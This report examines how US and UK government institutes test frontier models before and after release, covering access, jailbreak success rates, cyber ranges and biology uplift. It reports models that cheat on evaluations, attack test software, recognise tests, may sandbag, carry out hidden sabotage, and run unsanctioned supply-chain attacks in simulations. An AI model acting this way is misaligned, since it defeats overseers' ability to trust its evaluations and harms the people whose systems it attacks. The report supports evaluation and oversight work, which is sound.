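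The institute concluded that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models. Anthropic agreed that it would be harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but its own sabotage tests suggested that Mythos 5 was about as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier. Anthropic attributed the difference in results mainly to the choice of tasks and monitors. The institute's test had an important gap, because it did not use Anthropic's real monitoring arrangements. Some testers have come closer to real conditions. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies.

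Tests of Mythos 5 also showed the limits of this kind of access. The model could often complete both the legitimate and the harmful task without writing any reasoning, which left testers nothing to check. The institute also ran an experiment meant to tempt the model into cheating and deception, but got no results it trusted, partly because it ran out of time.

### Fine-tuning and the weights

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. A tester allowed to do this could remove the model's refusals without relying on a version the developer prepared, or could train the model to use an ability it seemed to be hiding. In their 2025 posts, neither company lists fine-tuning among the things it offered the institutes.

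Anthropic fine-tuned Mythos 5 on examples of successful hidden sabotage to see how stealthy it could become. The training raised its success rate from near zero, but a carefully optimised prompt worked better, reaching 9.2%, and testers need much less access to try prompts. This was one experiment on 24 tasks, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning is redundant, but it does suggest that testers with less access miss some things because they have limited time and skill.

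A tester who held the weights could do all of this without asking the company, and could continue after the company stopped supporting the tests. The tester could also examine the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. Anthropic's staff used activations to look for signs that Mythos 5 recognised a test without mentioning it. The UK institute, which relied on the model's text, reported that it could not be sure its results reflected behaviour in real use, because a model might behave differently when it suspects a test without writing down that suspicion.

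None of these accounts says that either institute received the weights of an OpenAI or Anthropic model. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a page on its safety practices last updated in July 2026, the company runs internal evaluations on its own infrastructure, and external evaluations use API access. The British testers therefore probably sent their requests to computers Anthropic controlled, and the company could have ended the test by closing the connection. OpenAI's references to custom configurations and "bespoke work" suggest a similar arrangement, but its 2025 post does not specify where the models ran.

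The US institute might be an exception. Its May 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments, which governments normally cut off from the public internet, so a model would probably have to run inside the environment on government-approved hardware. The announcement does not make clear whether that has happened, or who would control the weights if it did.

### Is query-only access enough?

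*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving testers white-box access, which lets them examine the model's inner workings. A black-box tester searches by trial and error, so a clean result may only mean that they missed the right prompt. A tester with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer, fine-tune the model to see which behaviours are easy to bring out, and look for knowledge that doesn't appear in its outputs.

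*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends the simpler method, black-box queries, on the grounds that they provide concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers disagree less than it seems, because this one treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and leaves open when an auditor needs more. But its claim that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice is too strong. Mythos 5 was right 84% of the time when the UK institute asked it to tell records of real use from artificial copies, and a model that can do this so well may behave differently for a tester than for a customer.

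Developers have serious reasons for limiting testers' access, and the strongest is the risk of theft. The weights of a leading model are extremely valuable, and each additional copy creates another opportunity to steal them. Anthropic judged that a highly capable state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. OpenAI now encrypts the checkpoints of its most capable model and has tightened access to them, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the London defence and security think tank RUSI, also identifies the danger that someone could use a tester's access to manipulate the model.

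Another concern is trade secrets, since a rival could learn from the design of a company's safeguards or train an imitation on a model's detailed reasoning. Deep access also takes engineering time. OpenAI's staff had to build special configurations for the British testers while preparing two launches.

These are strong reasons for not handing over the weights, but fairly weak ones for refusing a government tester a helpful-only version or the reasoning text over a secure connection, since both companies have now shared such things. A sensible compromise, as with the token probabilities for Mythos 5, is for the developer to keep the model on its own servers and build an interface for the measurement the tester needs. The tester then depends on the developer to build the interface and report its output honestly.

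### Was the tested version the one people used?

The model tested was often not exactly the same as the one released. The institute tested a "near-final" Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a "representative" GPT-5.5 and "early checkpoints" of Mythos 5. For its sabotage tests of Mythos 5, it had only a pre-release checkpoint of that model, but reran the older Claude models in their released versions. Training after the test could change a model's knowledge or how readily it refuses requests. Calling a model "representative" reflects the developer's judgement that nothing important changed.

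The model is also only part of what customers get. RUSI (2026) distinguishes a model, the trained network, from a system, which adds an interface, filters and a setting in which people use it. For Fable 5, Anthropic gave the UK institute the final launch version of the cyber safeguards, though testing was still under way at release. For GPT-5.5, the institute found a jailbreak, and OpenAI changed the safeguards several times in response. The institute could not check whether the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

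Even if the tested system exactly matches the one released on launch day, the two may later differ. Anthropic updates its system prompts (standing instructions given to the model in every conversation) and its classifiers on a different schedule from the models. Two days after releasing Fable 5, it revised the system card because it had changed the behavior of the safeguards against using the model to develop rival AI systems.

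Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. Safeguards on the public model make it hard to repeat the institute's tests there. In one test that involved writing attacks on browser software, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts. On most interfaces, flagged requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead, so someone trying to confirm the institute's cyber results through the public product would mostly be testing that model.

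A repeat test of only ten attempts would also miss quite a large change in the model, because results vary by chance. Mythos 5 completed one of the institute's simulated attacks in six of ten attempts. If its true success rate were exactly 60% and the attempts were independent, another ten attempts would produce between four and eight successes about 90% of the time.

A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights it submitted for testing, a short code that changes if even one weight changes. Checking whether the model in use has the same fingerprint requires access to the weights on the company's servers, which customers don't have. An institute could ask for that access, or at least retest the launched model through the same private interface and publish whether the results still held.

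## How the two joint tests of 2024 were done and what they found

In 2024 the two institutes published full technical reports on two joint tests, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Newer models have since overtaken both. The research group Epoch AI ranks o1 124th and the upgraded Sonnet 157th out of 248 models on its public page *o1*. The two models' scores in the joint tests are therefore no use for judging a current risk, but the method is still worth studying, and the reports give enough detail for an outsider to redo some of the arithmetic.

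### Who tested what

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) each ran their own tests. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the summary that accompanied the first report, calls the tests "separate but complementary", while MLex, a regulatory news service, calls them "parallel" in *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). According to the Sonnet report, the institutes worked together on the methods and on interpreting the findings. They gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release, and did the same with OpenAI for o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

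| Subject | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark | Findings unpublished |
| Cyberattack | 40 public challenges | 47 challenges, 32 of them private |
| Software and AI development | 9 machine-learning tasks | 14 groups of tasks, some on general reasoning |
| Safeguards (Sonnet only) | 4 jailbreaks | 4 jailbreaks |

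With the work divided this way, comparing the two institutes' results had some chance of revealing a mistake by either one. But there was little direct replication, because the institutes mostly used different tasks. If their results disagreed, it would be hard to tell whether the tasks or the testers were responsible. They came closest to replication when testing safeguards, where the US institute used a jailbreak that the British institute had developed.

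Neither report gives the dates or length of its test. Both state only that access was for "a limited period" before release. The upgraded Sonnet was released on 22 October and o1 on 5 December, so the tests must have ended by those dates.

Both institutes tested pre-release versions of the models. The early version of o1 they received often made mistakes when it called tools or formatted its output, and it lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public model. This may be why the second report has no safeguards test, although the institutes didn't give a reason.

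### Preparing the model and choosing comparisons

Most of the tests ran the model as an agent, meaning it could act on a computer as well as answer questions. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything that had happened so far. The model replied with a command, which the software ran inside an isolated virtual computer. The software then added the output to the next message. This continued until the model submitted an answer or reached its message limit.

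An agent can fail a task for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a tool that times out. The institutes therefore began with a separate set of practice tasks, read through the results, and adjusted the prompts and tools before running the full set. For o1, problems remained after the full run, so the staff went back to the practice tasks, made more repairs and ran everything again. The institutes expected that users with more time would find better elicitation techniques than theirs.

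The testers also ran older models on the same tasks. For the upgraded Sonnet, these were the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o from August and its o1-preview from September, although they didn't run every model on every test. For o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet. Anyone could already use these older models, so the comparison gave a rough idea of how much a new release would add to what attackers could already do.

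These comparisons were not fair, because the set-up did not suit all the models equally. In the first test, the institutes had tuned their agents mainly for the two Claude models. They considered this cautious because it made them less likely to miss a real advance in the new Sonnet. The second test may instead have been biased against the model being tested. The UK institute had developed the set-up for its software and reasoning tasks using the upgraded Sonnet and GPT-4o, and it made only essential fixes afterwards.

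The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools, which probably lowered its score on a British task called Bugged Tools. In this task, the model has to use software tools that may be faulty and notice when they are. o1 succeeded in only 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for the older o1-preview, and it's unlikely that OpenAI's newer model was so much less able.

Comparing new models with older ones can also miss risk that builds up gradually, with each model only slightly more dangerous than the last. A fixed threshold, such as the level of help that would let a novice carry out a serious attack, would avoid this problem, but neither report used one.

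### Biology questions, with and without tools

The US institute tested biology with LAB-Bench, a benchmark of questions about practical laboratory work. The five sets it used, out of eight, cover DNA and protein sequences (600 questions), tables in research papers (244), figures in research papers (181), laboratory protocols (108) and molecular cloning, or copying and joining pieces of DNA (33).

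The model had to choose one answer to every question, and its score was the share it got right. Biologists with doctorates had taken the same test earlier, but they could skip questions. To make the scores comparable, the institute gave the biologists the average score from random guessing on each question they skipped, which is a quarter of a mark when there are four options.

The biologists had also been free to use outside software for the sequence and cloning questions. The US institute therefore gave the models a Python programming environment with packages for handling DNA sequences, and also ran the questions without it for comparison. With these tools, the upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than the human experts on sequences, about as well on tables, and much worse on cloning, protocols and figures. The tools clearly improved its sequence score but had no clear effect on its cloning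 score.

The tools also helped o1 with sequences, though it still scored slightly below the experts. On cloning, o1 matched the experts only when the institute asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. A user could do the same at little cost, so a score from a single try can understate how well the model can perform for users.

For the second report, the US institute also checked whether the models were getting answers by eliminating wrong options. It turned 200 of the sequence questions into open-ended ones, and scores generally fell. But many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one. For example, it gave the length of a DNA fragment as 380 when the answer key had 379. The multiple-choice format probably overstated the models' knowledge, while the strict marking of open answers understated it.

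The questions are about ordinary research and don't measure whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The US institute wrote that it remained uncertain how o1's abilities in biology would translate into real risks. To find out, it wanted studies in which people attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help.

The UK institute did not publish its biology findings for either model. Both reports state this without explaining why. Secrecy is easy to defend on such a sensitive subject, but the public saw only the results from a public benchmark about harmless research and can't tell whether the British results were more worrying.

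### Cyber challenges, and how 18 solved tasks became 45%

Both institutes tested hacking ability with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. Scoring is simple because the model passes only if it submits the right string.

The US institute used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. Each model made ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The main measure was Pass@10, the share of challenges that a model solved at least once. The reasoning is that a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and can try again if it hasn't. On a real network, though, failed attempts might alert the defenders.

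OpenAI's o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges (45%) at least once, and its average success rate per attempt was 34.5%. The upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview each solved 14 challenges (35%). o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model did. It solved one of these three in all ten attempts, another in three attempts and the last in one, but each counts equally towards the 45%.

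The US institute reported this score with a margin of 8.0 percentage points, which is the standard error. If each solved challenge counts as 1 and each unsolved one as 0, the spread of these values (their standard deviation) is the square root of 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.497. Dividing that by the square root of 39 (one less than the number of challenges) gives 0.080. If the institute had drawn a different 40 challenges of the same kind, the score would probably have fallen between 37% and 53%, and quite possibly outside that range. The usual 95% range is about twice as wide, from 29% to 61%.

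o1's lead over the models that scored 35% is modest evidence of a real advance. Their score had a margin of 7.6 points and the ranges overlap, but all the models attempted the same 40 challenges, so it is better to compare them on the challenges where their results differed. There were four, and only o1 solved them. If two equally good models differed on four challenges, the chance that a particular one would solve all four by luck is one in 16. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* similarly concludes that o1 was largely on a par with the earlier models, apart from some extra ability in cryptography.

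The margin of error accounts only for the choice of challenges, not for the effect of a better agent or a larger allowance of messages. The o1 model was still solving new challenges late in its allowance, when the other models had mostly stopped, so its true ability was probably somewhat higher than the test showed.

The organisers had recorded the fastest human team's time for each of the 40 challenges. That time was more than 75 minutes for 16 of them, and no model solved any of those 16 in either report. Real attacks on well-defended networks can take days or weeks. The models of 2024 were useful assistants for short, well-defined problems, but the test gave little reason to think they could run a serious attack alone. According to the AI Security Institute, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete unaided has since doubled every few months.

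The UK institute used 15 public challenges and 32 that its staff and outside experts had written privately. Public challenges and their solutions may have been in the models' training data, so private ones are a better test of skill. Experts also rated each challenge by the experience it required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with no training in security, an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience, and a "practitioner" has three to ten.

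The upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 non-expert challenges within ten attempts, compared with 82% for the original Sonnet. Of the 14 apprentice challenges, the upgraded Sonnet solved five (36%) and the original four (29%), a difference of only one challenge.

In December, o1 scored 79% on the non-expert challenges and 36% on the apprentice ones. The upgraded Sonnet, now one of the comparison models, scored 90% and 46%. Its apprentice score had risen by ten points in a month although the model was already on sale, and the number of challenges at that level had gone from 14 to 13. A ten-point difference on such a small set means very little. (The summary at the start of the o1 report gives o1's apprentice score as 46%, which seems to be a slip, since the results section and NIST's page both have 36%.)

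The British testers also examined how much help the upgraded Sonnet needed, which a success rate doesn't show. When the model failed a challenge, an expert gave it hints or stepped in to correct it. On a hard challenge that combined three security flaws, the model consistently found two of them but could not exploit the cryptographic one even with hints. On an easier challenge, it failed to write a working attack even after the tester supplied the correct strategy and a skeleton of the code. This method is closer to how a criminal would use a model, by working with it, and it helps distinguish a model that lacks one piece of knowledge from one that can't do the work at all.

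### Software and AI-development tasks

The institutes tested programming because a model that is good at building AI systems could speed up the whole field and could help to build a more dangerous specialised system. The US institute used tasks from MLAgentBench, a public benchmark that asks the agent to solve machine-learning problems or improve existing solutions. In one task, the agent has to train a program to identify sea creatures in underwater photographs.

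These tasks have degrees of success, so the institute put the results on a common scale. A simple starting solution scores 0%, and the best known human result scores 100%. Suppose the starting solution identifies 50% of the photographs correctly and the best human entry gets 90%. An agent that reaches 80% has covered 30 of the 40 percentage points between them, so it scores 75%.

The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% over five attempts at each of nine tasks, with a standard error of about 7 points. The original Sonnet averaged 46% (48% in the report's summary). The US institute did not consider the difference statistically significant. The difference also varied a lot between tasks. The upgraded model did much better at classifying images, but it scored 10% at making a language model run faster, compared with 47% for the original.

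The following month the US institute ran the benchmark again for the o1 report, with ten attempts per task and a larger message allowance. On average, o1 scored 48%, and the upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview both scored 49%. The original Sonnet, released in June, fell from 46% to 30%. The second set of averages covers only eight tasks, although the text still refers to nine, but the missing task explains very little of the fall. Chance and the new set-up must account for most of it. This 16-point drop for the same model is larger than the 11-point gap between the old and new Sonnets in November. Anyone who compares scores from different test reports should expect errors of this size.

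The UK institute's tasks would take a human expert anywhere from a few minutes to several hours. It had adapted just over half of the task groups from METR, an American organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own. The upgraded Sonnet succeeded in 66% of attempts at software engineering tasks, compared with 64% for the original, and in 47% of attempts at general reasoning tasks, compared with 35% for the best older model. In the second test, o1 scored 50% on software engineering, well below the upgraded Sonnet's 67%, and 57% on reasoning, almost the same as o1-preview.

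Longer tasks were much harder for all of them. One task, writing an efficient program to remove duplicates from a large set of sentences, takes an expert about six hours, and neither model ever completed it. The British staff read the upgraded Sonnet's attempts and found that it tended to try a plausible solution without first testing it on a small part of the data. They also acknowledged that they had run some tasks fewer times than planned and may have counted some technical faults as failures by the model.

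### Jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The safeguards test produced the clearest result in either report. The institutes took requests that the upgraded Sonnet would normally refuse, combined them with jailbreaks, and measured how often it complied. Many of the requests came from HarmBench, a public collection covering subjects such as cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons. Most of the jailbreaks were also public, and the institutes did little or nothing to adapt them to the new model.

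The UK institute's main jailbreak used a publicly known technique that its staff had tuned against the original Sonnet, where it had worked on 98.7% of the HarmBench requests at the first try. On the upgraded model, it worked on 77.8% at the first try and on 97.8% within five tries. For a British set of requests about fraud, self-harm and illegal sales, the figures were 71.8% and 85.3%.

If every try had an independent 71.8% chance of success, at least one of five tries would have worked on more than 99% of the requests. The actual figure was only 85.3%, so the model must have refused some requests consistently and others more or less by chance.

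To check whether their main jailbreak made the model's answers worse, the British testers also applied it to harmless but difficult science questions. The model got 60.6% right without the jailbreak and 60.1% with it, so its accuracy barely fell. In a separate test of agents carrying out harmful tasks with simulated tools, a simple template raised the model's compliance from 12.9% to 84.4%.

The US institute tried four jailbreaks, including the main British one, and scored the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% of answers scored 1, but with any of the four, at least half scored 4 or 5. A non-public, helpful-only version of the upgraded Sonnet did the scoring, because an ordinary model might have refused to read the material. Its scores matched those of the institute's staff exactly on 32 of 50 sample answers and came within one point on 47. But the staff had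 used the same 50 answers to tune the scoring, so it was probably less accurate on new ones.

Two teams with different scoring methods found that known tricks got past the model's refusals most of the time. They did not show that its answers would have worked. HarmBench has no answer key, so a confident but wrong set of instructions could still score well. The institutes also did not test other defences a company may have, such as monitoring for misuse and closing accounts. They noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models.

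### The criticism, and the releases that went ahead

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, considered the safeguards and biology results together in its commentary *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. It argued that "dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms are a terrible combination", and that in any other industry a key product that failed key safety tests would face a recall. The group wanted Congress to give the US institute a formal legal basis.

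The commentary's comparison of the upgraded Sonnet to a free expert for terrorists is overstated. The model did slightly better than experts on one of five sets of questions, about reading and manipulating DNA sequences, and clearly worse on three. The point about recalls is harder to dismiss, because a recall depends on a standard that the product has failed, and here there was none. The institutes wrote in both reports that their findings did not indicate whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had found that a motivated user could get past the safeguards, but nobody had decided in advance what should happen after such a finding.

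No public evidence shows that either test delayed or changed a release. Both companies had the initial findings before they launched their models. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* mentions the joint test of the upgraded Sonnet but none of its results. Anthropic concluded from its own analysis that the model did not need "ASL-3" safeguards, the stricter protections its policy reserves for more dangerous models. OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1 also mentions that the institutes tested a version of the model but omits the results.

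People therefore used the upgraded Sonnet for four weeks before the institutes published how easily its refusals could be bypassed, and o1 for 13 days before the second report came out. The companies may have made changes in private, but neither institute published a retest showing whether any changes had worked.

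## What tests in 2025 and 2026 found and what developers changed

Each of the two joint reports of 2024 covered a single model shortly before its release. By late October 2026, the AI Security Institute had listed no further joint report with the US institute on an unreleased American model, and both institutes had moved to working with OpenAI and Anthropic for months at a time. The testers looked for weaknesses, the company made fixes, and the testers attacked again. The companies came to prefer this approach. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) concluded that continuing work can go deeper than a single evaluation before launch, and Anthropic reported that outside teams find more complex faults once they know a system well.

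For a while the public learned less about individual models. In December 2025 the UK's AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on its work with more than 30 systems. The institute wanted to show trends and mostly left the models unnamed, so a company could receive a detailed list of its model's faults while its customers saw only anonymous results. In 2026 the institute again published results for named models, mainly on hacking and on how models behave when nobody is directing each step.

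### Weak safeguards and their repair

The best-documented repair followed the US institute's work on ChatGPT Agent. The institute's staff, with help from ChatGPT Agent itself, found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. The staff first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed both flaws within one business day.

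A team that knew only conventional software security, or only AI, might well have dismissed these flaws. But the American testers attacked the product after its release, so this was a success for government testing in general, but not for pre-deployment testing.

The UK institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards. In response, OpenAI changed parts of its products, corrected its policy enforcement, and trained some of its classifiers further. It did not publish how many of the reported weaknesses it fully repaired. OpenAI reported that the institute judged the complete system to have become substantially stronger. By the end, an attack that worked across many harmful requests required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings while the testers were developing it. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before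 the attack was ready.

Anthropic let both institutes test its classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. It patched one group of weaknesses and improved its detection of disguised requests. After one particularly effective jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack, a change it credits to the government testers. Anthropic gave no dates for the repairs, so it is unclear how long any weakness remained in a product on sale.

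Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which chose what to publish. The US institute endorsed this evidence in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), crediting the two institutes' work with "concrete security improvements", but referred readers to the companies' posts for details.

Staff at the UK's AISI attacked the biological safeguards of two leading AI systems released six months apart. An expert got past the older system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the newer system's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new technique, roughly 40 times as much effort. This supports the companies' claim that their biological safeguards improved, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from government testing. AISI attributes the progress to the extra layers of protection that several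 companies had added.

The same staff had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system they had tested. Some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely known techniques, and protection outside biology was often much weaker. More capable models were not reliably better defended. In data from a public competition, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The amount of work the developer had put into the defences mattered more. Testers' reports can therefore make a difference, but only at companies willing to act on them.

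### Help for novices in biology

In 2024 the US institute wanted studies of whether a model's help improves people's laboratory work, and the British biology results stayed secret. The trends report included some findings from such studies and some British biology results. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than biologists with doctorates on the British institute's open-ended questions.

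The institute also asked non-experts to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probability. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, this ratio would mean that about 54% of the group with a model did.

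Someone with a workable protocol may still fail to carry it out. AISI reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it published few details. Outsiders can't tell from what it published which released model helped most, or whether any developer changed a launch because of the findings.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

In April 2026 the UK institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also nearly too capable for the institute's challenges to measure. It solved five of the six longest challenges, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt under a tight computing limit. It solved the sixth on every attempt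 once the testers removed the limit.

A challenge of this kind tests one skill at a time. The institute built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, to test whether a model could combine many steps into one attack. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The model started with network access in both ranges and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

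Later in the year the institute built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for the model to find.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
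| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to distinguish models of similar ability. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good and their nine successes on The Last Ones were spread randomly across the 20 attempts, the first checkpoint would get three or fewer about 18% of the time. The step counts make comparison a little easier. The first checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. The first checkpoint also failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure doesn't show whether it could attack industrial equipment.

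The two spring ranges had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that real networks often have, and models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

Epoch AI reported that sceptics argued GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair reply to the more excited predictions about Mythos, but a weak objection to the institute's findings, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and the institute had claimed only that such models could break into poorly defended networks. Private testing by the security firm XBOW broadly supported the institute's findings. XBOW called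 Mythos Preview "a major advance", as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, but found that GPT-5.5 often did as well or better for less money when given more time.

The Zero Energy range partly addressed the objection that the targets were too easy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and the two models found unintended routes through it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, and that the median was 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute had spent five months on the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected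 this range to hold for a lot longer".

Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence of a high success rate, even with so few attempts, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage it only about one time in 20. But the conditions favoured the model. The institute had switched off the cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. In April the institute was planning ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Such tests would give much better evidence of the danger to a well-run company.

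### How fast the ability is growing

The institute summarises results on its cyber challenges as a time horizon, meaning the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, which means growing about 2.8 times in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or growth of about 5.9 times in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* said it was unclear whether the two models were a one-off jump or part of a faster trend.

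The upward trend is well supported. The February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out, and METR's results implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. The exact rate is less certain, because the institute had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and only six tasks were eight hours or longer. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could no longer show the limit of a model's ability and the institute needed harder ranges.

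### GPT-6 Astra's behaviour

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the UK institute also tested whether the model would attack real systems without being asked. AI agents that were only supposed to complete a cyber test had done so in several incidents that summer, including one at the institute in August. The institute used another AI system to simulate the whole setting, so that nothing Astra did could affect a real computer, and switched off the classifiers that would normally block such activity.

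In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that the target will later install. Astra ran such attacks in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

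OpenAI described the same model more favourably. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both results can be true, because a model may be well behaved in ordinary programming and reckless when its task is to hack something. The overview doesn't mention the institute's finding about the attacks, which the institute published 25 days after the launch.

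### Cheating, computing budgets and models that recognise a test

The UK institute has disclosed three problems that make its results harder to interpret. One is cheating, in which a model breaks a task's rules to reach the goal, for example by searching the internet for a published solution or attacking the software that runs the test. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models that the institute checked tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The US institute, CAISI, has found the same problem and built a tool to search its old test records for it.

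Asking the models about their cheating was little help, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. When a set-up error made a task impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems, which set off a security alert.

Successful cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, so it casts more doubt on an alarming result than on a reassuring one. Cheating can still weaken a finding that a model is safe enough to release. If a model spends its attempts on failed shortcuts, the test does not show what it can do, and in a test of whether it does honest work, unnoticed cheating counts as good behaviour. Checking for cheating also takes time, which testers lack before a launch. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says that staff review the records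 by hand and know of no successful cheating in their published results, though they can only find cheating they are able to recognise.

Limits on computing cause errors in the opposite direction. Testers cap the number of tokens a model can produce on a task, and a low cap can make the model look less capable than it is. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had found in March 2026 that the usual limits might be too low for recent models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the size of the effect. When AISI raised the limit on its cyber challenges from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the estimated time horizon of the best models rose from about two hours to about 14 hours. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

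If a developer had promised to hold back any model that could reliably complete eight-hour hacking tasks, the same model would pass with the smaller computing budget and fail with the larger one. A reassuring result therefore applies only up to the budget the testers used, and an attacker may use more. The gap grows with each generation because newer models gain more from extra computing. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so the estimated speed of progress also depends partly on the testers' budget. On a set of health questions, however, every model stopped improving well within its usual budget.

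A model's ability to recognise a test is the most serious problem for trusting a reassuring result, because more time and money may not solve it. Such a model might hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's trends report confirmed that models can subtly underperform when told to, but up to the end of 2025 researchers had not caught one doing so unprompted. The clues that reveal a test are hard to remove. In April 2026 the institute reported that an agent inside one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it, despite countermeasures.

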